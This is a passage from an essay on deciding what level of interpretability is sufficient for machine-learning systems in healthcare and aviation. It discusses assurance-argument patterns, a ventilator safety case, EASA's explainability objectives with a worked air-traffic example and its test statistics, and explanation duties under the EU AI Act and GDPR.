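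The investigator could first ask a specialist whether the map was correct. If it wasn't, she could have it corrected and run the second network again. A change from routine to urgent would show that the mistake in the map was enough to cause the wrong referral. If the map was correct, she could alter one region at a time to see which changes affected the referral. That would give her counterfactual explanations of the second network, but she would need to check that the altered maps still resembled real eyes. Otherwise the network's response to them might not reflect how it makes referrals for real patients.

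An argument that is sound for the clinic can therefore be nearly useless for the investigation. A regulator who approved the system based on that argument would need a second one before relying on the system to explain accidents.

### Different needs over a model's life

Since these needs change as a project goes on, Ward and Habli recommend issuing the argument in versions:

| Version of the argument | Stage of the project | Explanations needed | What they are for |
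|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Preparing the data | Global and local | Finding weaknesses in the data |
| First interim | Training the model | Global | Helping to design the model |
| Second interim | Checking the model | Global and local | Finding weaknesses in the model |
| Operational | Using the model | Local | Understanding individual decisions |

Developers often go back to earlier stages; for example, a weakness they find while checking the model may lead them to collect more data and revise the first version. The operational stage covers several needs. Clinicians may want an explanation with every output, someone supervising the system may need to know when to take over, and investigators need to reconstruct past decisions. The term "local" describes all of these, but it doesn't indicate how much time the recipient has.

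McDermid and colleagues give more detail in a table that combines stakeholders, purposes and timing with candidate methods. Among these methods, permutation importance shuffles the values of one input across the dataset and measures how much worse the model then performs. KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP divide a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory for sharing winnings among players. Adversarial examples are small, deliberate changes to an input that cause a model to make mistakes, and influential instances are the training cases that affected the model most.

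| Stakeholder | Purpose | Timing | Methods for the whole model | Methods for one prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Transparent models, adversarial examples, influential instances | None |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After the incident | Permutation importance, counterfactuals, TreeSHAP | KernelSHAP, counterfactuals |
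| Company providing the service | Confidence, compliance, sometimes improvement | Before deployment | Transparent models, adversarial examples, influential instances | None |
| Member of the public using the service | Challenge, consent and control | With the decision | None | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, transparent models |
| Expert user, such as a clinician | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the decision | Permutation importance, transparent models | Transparent models, counterfactuals |
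| Person the prediction is about | Challenge | With the decision | None | KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, transparent models |

The table treats purpose as a separate element, which the pattern's top claim does not, and may help a developer decide where to start looking for the right method. But it barely accounts for the setting, so a clinician on a quiet ward and one handling three emergencies belong in the same row.

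The accompanying text also gives reasons to doubt some of the entries. The table gives people who use a service directly, such as drivers, an explanation with each decision, but McDermid and colleagues doubt that drivers would find one useful. They say that people who want to challenge a prediction need an explanation afterwards, but the table provides it at the time of the decision. They also think adversarial examples and influential instances are better for improving a model during training than for explaining it, although both appear among the regulator's options.

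McDermid and colleagues call the table illustrative, so they might not see these as serious faults. They based the list of purposes on their experience working with developers, industry and regulators, and they ask for empirical research to check how stakeholders and purposes are related. The table is therefore informed expert opinion. It is useful for planning but too weak to show that a particular method will work for a particular person.

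Their comparison of two ventilator networks is relevant to the regulator's row. The networks were almost equally accurate, and both scored between 0.93 and 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model tells two groups of patients apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Only the feature-importance scores distinguished them, although both networks gave a lot of weight to how alert the patient was.

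Under the pattern, this counts as evidence for using a global explanation when a regulator is choosing between models. It doesn't show that a regulator would interpret the scores correctly or choose better because of them.

### Explanations as evidence for safety

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) includes explanations of a ventilator model in a partial safety case. The top claim is that the model meets the safety requirement that its predictions of when a patient can come off the ventilator are timely. If the breathing tube comes out too early, doctors may have to put it back urgently, and leaving it in too long exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia.

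Interpretability first enters the argument in the choice of model type. The chosen network scored 0.923 on the measure described above, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression (a simple formula) and 0.808 for a decision tree. In this case, at least, either simpler model would have performed a fair amount worse. Rudin could reply that ordinary logistic regression and decision trees are not the best transparent models available for data like this. Jia and colleagues agree with her that a transparent model should be chosen if it performs about as well.

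They next used explanations to decide which patients to train on. Some patients had needed the tube again within 48 hours, perhaps because doctors removed it too early, and a model trained on these cases might learn to recommend removing it too early. Jia and colleagues trained one network with these patients and one without them, and picked a test patient on whom the two networks disagreed. The patient should have stayed on the ventilator, but the network trained with the failed cases predicted that she was ready to come off it.

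To find out which training cases were responsible, they could have removed each case in turn and retrained the network, but this would have taken too long. Instead they used a formula that estimates the effect of giving a training case *z* slightly more weight:

influence on the test patient's error ≈ −∇*L*(*z*_test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* measures the network's error on a case, and ∇*L* gives the direction of parameter change that would increase that error fastest. *H* describes how the average training error curves as the parameters change. If the result is positive, giving the training case more weight makes the prediction for the test patient worse.

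Three of the 15 most harmful training cases were patients whose tubes had been reinserted. When Jia and colleagues looked more widely at the most influential failed cases, they also found more that harmed the prediction than helped it, so they excluded these patients. The evidence is suggestive, but it concerns one test patient, chosen because the networks disagreed about her. Three out of 15 is also remarkable only if such patients made up much less than a fifth of the training data.

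Two more sets of explanations help to check the finished model. The patient's alertness has the highest average importance score, followed by the concentration of oxygen supplied, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Several of these factors appear in a published checklist for deciding when to remove a ventilator, and clinicians agreed that the ranking made sense. This makes it less likely that the model depends on something absurd. London would reply that the model still needs testing, even if its ranking matches doctors' expectations.

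The other set contains three counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman. The model's output for her was 0.93, and anything above 0.5 meant staying on the ventilator. The smallest counterfactual changed five of the 25 inputs and lowered the output to 0.44. One of the changes was passing a trial of unaided breathing. Jia and colleagues take the number of changes as a sign that the model is robust for this patient, because a small disturbance would be unlikely to reverse the prediction. But finding three counterfactuals doesn't rule out a fourth with fewer changes. They acknowledge that one patient can't establish robustness in general, and they mark that claim as unfinished in the diagram.

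These explanations serve a different purpose from those in Ward and Habli's pattern. In the retinal example, the explanation is part of the product, and clinicians see it whenever they use the system. In the ventilator argument, developers and regulators use explanations to decide whether the model is safe, and clinicians might never see them. We can therefore infer little about whether explanations would help clinicians from evidence that they helped developers find a problem in the data.

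Jia and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals could help a clinician plan how to get a patient ready, but no hospital had used the model. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but can't establish safety on their own, and that clinical trials will often be necessary too. They also report that researchers have no agreed measures for evaluating explanation methods. One study found that simple gradient-based explanations passed basic checks, while another, using different measures, found nothing special about them.

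### Deciding what counts as sufficient

The pattern is most useful for exposing vague claims. A company that says its model is "explainable" has to specify what people can understand, who those people are and when they will need the explanation. A reviewer can then challenge each part. In the investigation example, specifying the audience was enough to reveal that nobody had explained the second network.

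The argument is weak because Ward and Habli don't define "sufficiently". They give no threshold for fidelity, comprehension or anything else, so two developers could complete the same diagram to very different standards. One might require a controlled trial with clinicians, while the other might just ask a colleague whether the display looks clear. Each project needs its own threshold rather than a universal one, because the level people need depends on the context.

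Suppose a hospital decides that clinicians on shift must be able to identify the main reason for a prediction within 20 seconds in at least 90% of cases. The developer tests 30 clinicians on one case each, and 27 succeed. That is exactly 90%, but it's weak evidence that the system meets the requirement. If the true success rate were only 80%, a result at least this good would still occur about 12% of the time. Success in 29 out of 29 cases would be much stronger evidence, because with a true rate of 90% or less it would happen less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

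Even then, the developer would have shown only that clinicians can identify the reason. They might still follow the model when it is wrong. A claim that explanations reduce over-reliance needs its own threshold and its own test, which has to include wrong predictions and compare clinicians who see explanations with clinicians who don't.

Ward and Habli also say little about setting. They mostly ask whether the audience can get the explanation where they need it. That excludes an explanation that only engineers can produce, but it leaves out workload, the consequences of delay and what else might catch a mistake. A tool that displays its explanations in the clinic passes even if the clinician has no time to read them on a busy night. A developer could include these details in the context variable, but the pattern doesn't prompt her to do so.

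A diagram in Jia and colleagues' paper partly fills this gap. It represents safety as a hexagon whose corners are performance, data management, interface design, robustness, explainability and other safety controls. This makes it easier to see that a model with modest explanations may be acceptable where other protections are strong. But Jia and colleagues don't yet know how to measure most of these six factors, so a hospital can't use the diagram to work out how much one protection makes up for the lack of another.

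### Later patterns and safety cases

Burr and Leslie restate the pattern's top claim and criticise the way it ties interpretability to safety. A patient may need an explanation to give informed consent even if the system is safe without one. Burr and Leslie acknowledge that the pattern might also serve purposes other than safety, because its first step is to ask why a project needs interpretability. A lender, for example, could use it to argue that rejected applicants can understand and challenge decisions.

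They also say that patterns usually come from a collection of similar arguments, which limits how far a pattern will transfer to other fields. Ward and Habli built their pattern from an earlier diagnostic pattern and the research literature, then illustrated it with one published system. It is a reasonable proposal, but it doesn't have the record of success that would justify reusing it with confidence.

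The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* borrows parts of it for digital mental-health technologies. The Institute, a British research centre, based its version mainly on workshops with people who had an interest in these technologies, including some who had used them. Its pattern separates explanations of how an organisation built and managed a system from explanations of particular outcomes. It then asks for arguments about four things:

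- transparency and accountability, including who funded the system and any conflicts of interest
- responsible management of the project, including whether the model is interpretable and whether people can understand what the organisation tells them
- informed decisions, including the ability to challenge an outcome
- lasting effects, since a chatbot that keeps giving the same bad explanation will lose people's trust

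The workshops brought in concerns that safety engineers might miss, such as funding. The Alan Turing Institute also recognises that what counts as accessible may depend on how much time people have, and mentions urgent decisions in high-risk care. Including time gives a better account of setting than considering availability alone.

However, the new pattern deliberately leaves the choice of evidence to developers and regulators. The Alan Turing Institute argues that nobody can prescribe the evidence without knowing the model's use, type and audience, and that many of the relevant standards don't exist yet. It instead offers general questions, such as whether the evidence is relevant to the claim and whether there is enough of it. The Institute's argument is a fair reason not to impose one test on everybody, but the questions don't help developers work out how much evidence is enough.

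The problem extends beyond interpretability. *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (2024), which covers research from 2003 to 2023, leaves it to future work to develop a measure of confidence in cases built from patterns. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies available by August 2025. They looked for weaknesses such as arguments that compare a system with an existing one without setting an explicit threshold, and evidence with no stated standard of quality.

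Lee and colleagues also explain why an argument about an AI system may not stay valid for long. Engineers can usually freeze aircraft software once a regulator has certified it, but a company that builds on someone else's language model may not control when that model changes. The model's behaviour can also depend on the instructions and tools it receives. Developers have begun to write safety cases for such models, and some researchers propose linking the claims in them to live measurements so that a change in the system prompts a review.

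Even a successful trial of an explanation is therefore good evidence for only a limited time. If the supplier replaces the model, a display that clinicians tested last month may describe the new model badly, even though it looks the same and still appears at the right time in the right clinic. Jia and colleagues say developers should regenerate their explanations whenever a model changes. Developers should probably also repeat at least some of the tests with people, because a clinician who has learned to rely on the old explanations may not notice that the new ones are worse.

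None of this work settles whether the original pattern helps the people who would use it. Ward and Habli left it to future research to show practitioners the pattern and improve it based on their comments, and it isn't clear that anyone has. Habli also co-wrote both ventilator papers, so they offer little independent support. It's encouraging that the Turing Institute borrowed the pattern, since this shows that other specialists found it a useful starting point, but it doesn't test whether the pattern helps its intended users.

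Researchers could test the pattern by giving two groups of engineers the same model and asking them to argue that it is interpretable enough for a particular hospital, with only one group using the pattern. The model's explanations would contain known faults, such as a display that takes two minutes to load or a surrogate that fails on borderline patients. If the group using the pattern found more of the faults, developers would have a good reason to adopt it.

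## Technical standards and written requirements

Ward and Habli left each developer to decide how much interpretability is sufficient. A regulator can narrow that choice by publishing what it expects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began to do this in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper sets out objectives for companies that want approval for safety-related systems, such as a tool that suggests where a pilot should divert. For many objectives, it adds "anticipated means of compliance", an early view of what would satisfy them. The objectives aren't binding, and EASA doesn't present them as definitive guidance.

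Aviation regulators have a particular reason to want explanations. Under DO-178C, a long-established standard for aircraft software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), they can't trace a neural network's behaviour this way, because it comes from training and no requirements document specifies it. An engineer who wants to know why the network did something therefore can't look up the requirement behind it.

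### Two kinds of explainability

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people useful information about how a system produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". What is appropriate depends on the recipient, and EASA identifies four groups:

- people who develop the system, such as software engineers and data scientists
- people who approve it, such as certification authorities
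- people who work with it, such as pilots and air traffic controllers
- people who analyse what it did, such as maintenance staff and safety investigators

Developers, certifiers and investigators want to see the system's inner workings in detail, so EASA groups their needs under "development and post-ops explainability". Pilots and controllers need "operational explainability", which has to suit their current task.

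Mehmeti and Gigante (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, describe EASA's scheme as having three types, with a separate one for after operations. Keeping that type separate makes sense because a certifier who finds a gap in the evidence can ask the developer for another analysis before approving the system, but an investigator can't recover information that nobody recorded. EASA addresses this with objectives on data recording.

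### Objectives for engineers, certifiers and investigators

The explainability objectives run from EXP-01 to EXP-19. Under the first two, the company lists everyone who needs explanations, apart from the end users, states what expertise it expects them to have, and works out what they need. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help to find remaining bias, and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviour. The last aim is ambitious because an explanation can reveal an unintended behaviour but can't prove there are no others.

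EXP-03 concerns the choice of explanation methods. For networks that process images, EASA mentions pictures of what the network's filters respond to for explaining the whole model, and saliency maps for explaining a single output. It calls these examples illustrative and expects research to change them. A company that chooses saliency maps would still have to deal with the instability Lipton warned about.

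The next six objectives concern what the system can report about itself and what it leaves behind:

| Objective | What the company should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of how confident the system is in its output |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs are within the conditions for which the company guarantees performance |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs are within the specified performance limits |
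| EXP-07 | A check that confidence is at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | A record of the results of these three checks |
| EXP-09 | A record of the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and a way to retrieve it |

EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range. Suppose a tool for predicting aircraft paths is wrong 2% of the time in calm weather and 10% of the time in strong winds. If 5% of flights meet strong winds, the overall error rate is 2.4%. If the company installs the tool somewhere windier, where 40% of flights meet strong winds, the rate rises to 5.2%. The tool is now wrong more than twice as often, even though every flight is within the range the company tested.

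Checks like these help a person decide whether to rely on an output, although they don't explain why the system produced it. A busy controller may find them more useful than an explanation. But a confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. If the system is right in only 70% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, the figure will lead people to follow bad advice.

EASA gives the most detail on recording, because three groups use the data for different purposes. The organisation that operates the system monitors whether people are using it safely. The company that built the system looks for gradual changes, such as inputs that no longer resemble the training data. Official investigators use the records to reconstruct what happened before an accident.

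For an investigation, the records should show the order of inputs and outputs and when communication between the system and its user deteriorated. The company may have to record voices or images of the user's workstation to show this. If the system is on an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep its contents for long periods without power. The company also has to supply tools that convert the data into a readable form.

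These records can show what the system did, but an investigator will often have to rerun the model to find out why, as in the eye-disease example. That requires the exact version that was running at the time. EASA covers version control and archiving under a separate objective, CM-01, so a company should plan record-keeping and version control together.

### Objectives for people using the system

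For operational explainability, EASA proposes five attributes: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. For each output that matters to a user's task, the company first works out what explanation is needed. An explanation is understandable if the user perceives it correctly, can make sense of it during the task and can act on it.

It is relevant if the user can judge from it whether the system's decision is appropriate. This is a demanding standard, since a controller might understand exactly why a tool recommends a turn and still be unable to tell whether the turn is a good idea. EASA suggests what an explanation could contain to help with this:

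- the goal of the decision
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- the reasoning, or the weight given to each factor
- the features of the situation that the system took into account
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of the data

The level of abstraction is how much detail an explanation contains. EASA says an experienced user needs different detail from a novice, who may want more help to follow a proposal. In an urgent situation, the explanation should be concise because the user can't absorb a long one. It can be more detailed when the user's workload is low. Designers can set the level in advance, let users choose it, or have the system adjust it within fixed limits. Users should also be able to ask for more detail.

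EASA's third reason for varying the detail is less convincing than the others. EASA says that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while people who don't may ask for more. This plausibly describes what users want, but it is a poor guide to what they should get. The person who trusts a system most is probably the most likely to follow it when it is wrong, and a shorter explanation gives her less chance to notice the error. A company that cut the detail for trusting users could easily work against EASA's objective ET-02, which says the system should carry no risk of creating over-reliance.

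The guidance on timeliness starts with training, before anyone uses the system. Users learn how the system works and can later draw on that knowledge to interpret what it does, which EASA calls "latent explainability". This takes no time in an emergency, but the knowledge is general and may not explain an unusual output.

During use, an explanation can come before, during or after the system's action. If a system can lower an aircraft's wheels, EASA wants the crew to know before it does so, because lowered wheels affect how the aircraft flies and an unexpected change could startle the crew. Information about decisions with long-term effects can come during the action. An explanation can come afterwards if the user asks for one, if the company has a reason to delay it, or if the situation is too urgent for a real-time explanation to help.

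EASA advises giving information about short-term tactical actions beforehand, but also postponing explanations in urgent situations. These recommendations can conflict because many tactical actions are urgent. One way to reconcile them is to tell the crew beforehand what is about to happen, such as the wheels coming down, and explain why later.

EASA addresses validity in one sentence, under EXP-17, which states that the company should ensure that the explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways to meet its objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not this one. Validity is the attribute closest to fidelity, which Rudin thinks post-hoc explanations lack. A company could follow the rest of the guidance and still give a controller a clear, concise and timely explanation that misdescribes the model.

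### How authority and risk change the requirements

EASA classifies systems by how much authority they have, and the explanation that the end user needs depends heavily on this:

| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | What the end user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the user without changing how she works | A better display of nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing design rules |
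| 1B | Helps the user make a decision | An assistant that suggests a diversion | Enough to use the output in her decision |
| 2A | Performs agreed tasks under her oversight | Automatic configuration for landing | Enough to cooperate with the system |
| 2B | Works jointly with her and can reallocate tasks | A virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate with it |
| 3A | Acts independently unless she overrides it | One person managing several drones | Enough to override it |
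| 3B | Acts with no end user | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, as there is no end user |

The end user's need for explanations therefore disappears at the highest level of automation. However, EASA expects certifiers, engineers and investigators to need them at every level from 1 to 3. Their role probably becomes more important as automation increases, because a fully autonomous aircraft has no pilot who might notice and correct a strange decision.

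Criticality, meaning how serious a failure could be, is largely independent of these levels. An improved traffic display is only Level 1A, but failing to show an aircraft could cause a collision. A company can't assume that a system is low-risk just because a human makes every decision.

EASA combines the two measures in a table of objectives. Depending on criticality, a company must satisfy an objective with independent checking, must satisfy it without independent checking, or may choose whether to satisfy it. EASA expects the objectives for engineers, certifiers and investigators to depend mainly on criticality.

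EASA says it will initially reject applications that use machine learning in aircraft components at the two highest levels of criticality, and it sets similar limits for ground systems. It cites limited experience with the guidance and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives. Under this policy, such a component could not be approved even if it met the objectives and came with an excellent explanation.

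At lower levels, a company that can't fully meet the explainability objectives may be able to add another safeguard, such as monitoring the model's outputs and switching to a conventional backup when they look wrong, or letting the user turn the function off. EASA thus formally recognizes that the explanation people need depends on what else protects them. But it doesn't specify how much a backup can make up for, and it doesn't accept one as a substitute for the safety assessment.

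### The proposed rules

EASA published its first formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, for comment on 10 November 2025. EASA says it contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the rulemaking builds on the second issue of the concept paper, so the objectives described above are probably a good guide to what the rules will cover.

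The first proposal creates a general framework for all aviation sectors. A second will connect it to existing aviation rules, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that the second would appear in 2026, but EASA (2026) did not list it among its recent work for a conference of aviation authorities that September. The first was still a proposal at that time.

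EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It covers Level 3 systems and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. EASA plans no further issues under its current programme. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the programme's consolidation phase, which includes the rulemaking, to 2024–2027.

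The aviation standards body EUROCAE is also developing an AI standard, ED-324. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives the standard's target date as December 2026. Companies may eventually get more help from ED-324 than from the rules, since regulators often leave technical methods to industry.

None of this has produced a general measure of sufficient interpretability. In its conference paper, EASA still describes the right level of explanation as one that fits the safety and operational context. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether that person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The company should ask the same question about an explanation, and has to answer it with evidence from its own system.

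### A general specification from ISO and IEC

Companies in other industries can use *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines explainability as a property that enables "a given human audience" to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. The specification uses "explainability" as its umbrella term and is meant to help organisations comply with regulations, whatever term those regulations use.

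The specification organises the subject in three ways that are relevant to context:

| Part | Headings |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders' objectives | AI user, developer, product or service provider, platform provider, system integrator, data provider, evaluator, auditor, AI subject, relevant authorities |
| Stages of the life cycle | Inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, retirement |
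| Properties of explanation needs | Expertise of the audience, the activity the explanation is part of, scope, completeness, depth, reasoning path, whether the explanation is implicit or explicit |

The list of stakeholders is longer than EASA's and includes the AI subject, whom an aviation regulator might overlook. It has no separate heading for accident investigators, though they could come under "other authorities".

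For three stages of the life cycle, ISO/IEC also distinguishes between working on explanations and using them in other work. During verification, for example, a company has to evaluate whatever produces its explanations, and it can use those explanations to evaluate the model.

The seven named properties of explanation needs do not include timing, although EASA includes it in its definition of explainability. Life-cycle stages distinguish explanations before deployment from those after it, but a stage can last for years, which is too coarse for a controller who may have only seconds. A team that used the seven properties as its only checklist could specify the depth of an explanation and forget to specify when it should arrive.

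ISO/IEC presents the specification as guidance on which approaches and methods suit which objectives. The specification can help a team notice a missing stakeholder or choose between a numerical and a visual explanation, but the team still has to decide how well the explanation must work.

### From an objective to a test

EASA's EXP-11 requires explanations to be "clear and unambiguous". A certifier can't test whether a company's explanations meet this requirement until the company specifies who must find them clear, how quickly and how often. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, describes a similar gap in EASA's approach to training models, which sets objectives without regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use to meet them.

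Clearly worded requirements can also be incomplete. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* separates the quality of individual requirements from the completeness of the whole set. A company could write ten precise requirements about what controllers see and none about what investigators can recover. EASA's objectives to list end users and other stakeholders should make that omission less likely, as long as the company makes the lists before it designs the explanations.

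Researchers in UK air traffic control have started to apply the objectives. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) concerns a digital twin, a detailed simulation of UK airspace in which AI agents can control the traffic. One claim in its assurance argument is that the agents can explain their plans accurately enough. Controllers traditionally track flights on paper strips or their electronic equivalents, and the simulation can present an agent's plans in the same form. It can also log the agent's behaviour for later review, following EASA's guidance on records.

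To assess validity, the researchers rely on people judging how well the agents plan. An experienced controller can recognise a bad plan, but she might also approve a sensible plan that the agent isn't following, so her approval doesn't establish that the plan explains the agent's behaviour. Engineers could test this more directly by comparing each plan with the instructions the agent later gives. For example, if an agent plans to let one aircraft pass before it clears another to climb, they can check the log to see whether it did so.

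### Three requirements for one air-traffic tool

A hypothetical tool watches radar tracks and flight plans, warns a controller when two aircraft may come too close, and recommends a turn or a change of height. The controller decides what to do, so the tool is at Level 1B. The requirements below show what a testable specification might look like for three of the people who need explanations. The numbers are invented, and a company would have to justify its own.

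| | Controller | Certifier | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | With the recommendation, and readable in 5 seconds. If 105 seconds or less remain before the aircraft are too close, after the event | Eight weeks before the decision on approval, and again before any change to the model | Within 24 hours of a request, for five years after the event |
| Form | On the radar display: the other aircraft, the main reason for the manoeuvre, and a warning if conditions are outside those tested | A report on what the recommendations depend on across all tested conditions, with access to the model to check it | A timed record of inputs, recommendations, the display and the controller's actions, with the version of the model that was running |
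| Acceptance test | In a busy simulation, at least 59 of 61 controllers identify the main reason in time. In a second trial, explanations lead controllers to reject more faulty recommendations, and at most 2 percentage points more sound ones | Independent engineers who have only the reports correctly label at least 18 of 20 models as sound or faulty | The stored model reproduces all of 299 recorded recommendations, and an outside team finds the cause of at least 8 of 10 staged incidents |

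The controller's five seconds come from a time budget. Suppose the tool usually gives 120 seconds' warning. She needs 30 seconds to check the surrounding traffic, and her instruction, the pilot's reply and the manoeuvre take another 75. That leaves 15 seconds, and on a busy shift she may have three recommendations at once, which leaves five seconds for each. If the tool gives only 105 seconds' warning, she has no time to read an explanation, so it should show the recommendation and any warning about its reliability, and leave the explanation until later.

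Each of the 61 controllers would see one timed case. If only 90% of controllers in general could identify the reason in time, at least 59 of the 61 would succeed just under 5% of the time. Passing is therefore fairly good evidence that more than 90% can do it. The simulation has to be busy, because controllers could succeed much more often on a quiet afternoon than on a difficult shift.

The second trial, which checks whether controllers still follow bad advice, would need to be larger. If explanations raised the rejection of faulty recommendations from 50% to 70%, the company would need roughly 90 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Showing that explanations do little harm would take far more data. If controllers normally reject 5% of sound recommendations, the company would need nearly 1,500 decisions in each group to rule out an increase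 of more than two percentage points. Decisions by the same controller aren't fully independent, so the actual numbers would be higher.

The certifier has plenty of time, so her test can be much harder. The company trains 20 versions of the model, gives ten of them deliberate faults, such as a dependence on the airline's call sign, and produces the same kind of report for each version. Engineers who tossed a coin to decide which versions were faulty would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts. One weakness of this test is that deliberate faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

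The certifier can also check individual statements in the report. If the company claims that call signs make no difference, her engineers can change the call sign in 3,000 cases drawn at random from the tested conditions and run the model again. If no recommendation changes, she can be 95% confident that the call sign matters in fewer than 0.1% of such cases. This tests the validity of the claim without relying on whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

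The investigator's records have to include what the display showed as well as the model's calculations. Tomsett and colleagues would want her to see the explanation that was available at the time, but she also needs to know whether it reached the screen, because a controller who ignored a clear warning made a very different mistake from one who never received it.

A computer can rerun old recommendations automatically, so the company can test many of them. If it chooses 299 records at random and the stored models reproduce every one, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its records would fail. The sample should include records from model versions that the company has since replaced. Some AI systems also use random numbers to produce an output, so the same inputs can give different results. If the tool worked this way, the company would have to store those random numbers too. Otherwise,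 an investigator might rerun the case and get a recommendation that the controller never saw.

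## Legal duties to explain

EASA's objectives aren't binding yet, but legislators in Europe and the United States have already imposed some duties to explain. These duties differ in who must receive an explanation, when, and what it must contain. Before a bank uses a credit-scoring model it has bought, it needs to know how accurate the model is and for which groups of people. A loan officer needs to know when to overrule a score, and a rejected applicant wants to know why they were turned down.

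### Three recipients under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, deals with these people in separate articles. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is its "provider" and the organisation that uses it is its "deployer". The three articles below concern "high-risk" systems, which include models for judging people's creditworthiness.

Article 13 sets out the provider's duties to the deployer. The system must be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with instructions the bank can understand. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The provider must also describe any features that help to explain outputs, but only "where applicable".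 A provider whose system has no features for explaining individual scores therefore doesn't clearly breach Article 13, as long as the bank can interpret the scores and use them appropriately.

Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system while it is running. The provider must design the system so that they can understand its limits, notice when something has gone wrong, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Lending and emergency dispatch are both high-risk uses, but an interface that is good enough for a loan officer with a week to decide might be inadequate for someone using software to rank emergency calls.

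Article 14 adds a safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A second opinion may be more useful here than an explanation of which facial features the model matched.

Article 86 gives the applicant the right to ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation if the bank used the model's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects and that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must tell her what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but it doesn't have to explain how the model works inside. To give this explanation, the bank may have to rely on what the provider supplied under Article 13.

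Article 86 also sets no deadline. An explanation that arrives six months after a mortgage refusal could still help the applicant complain, but would come too late to save the house purchase.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and credit assessment is among the uses it covers. Guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, also gives the new date for the uses listed in Annex III.

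| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the requirements in Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is less clear whether it was delayed too. An applicant could argue that her right to an explanation began on the original date. The bank could reply that the right depends on the high-risk rules and has no effect until they apply. She would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone until December 2027.

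### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covers many automated decisions, whether or not the system counts as high-risk. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

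Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The organisation normally has a month to reply, and can take up to two more if the request is complex. Other articles require it to provide information about the logic when it obtains her data. It can then only describe how it makes decisions in general, since it hasn't yet decided anything about her.

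The most detailed guidance on Article 15(1)(h) comes from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. In an earlier case about the German company SCHUFA, the Court had decided that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it.

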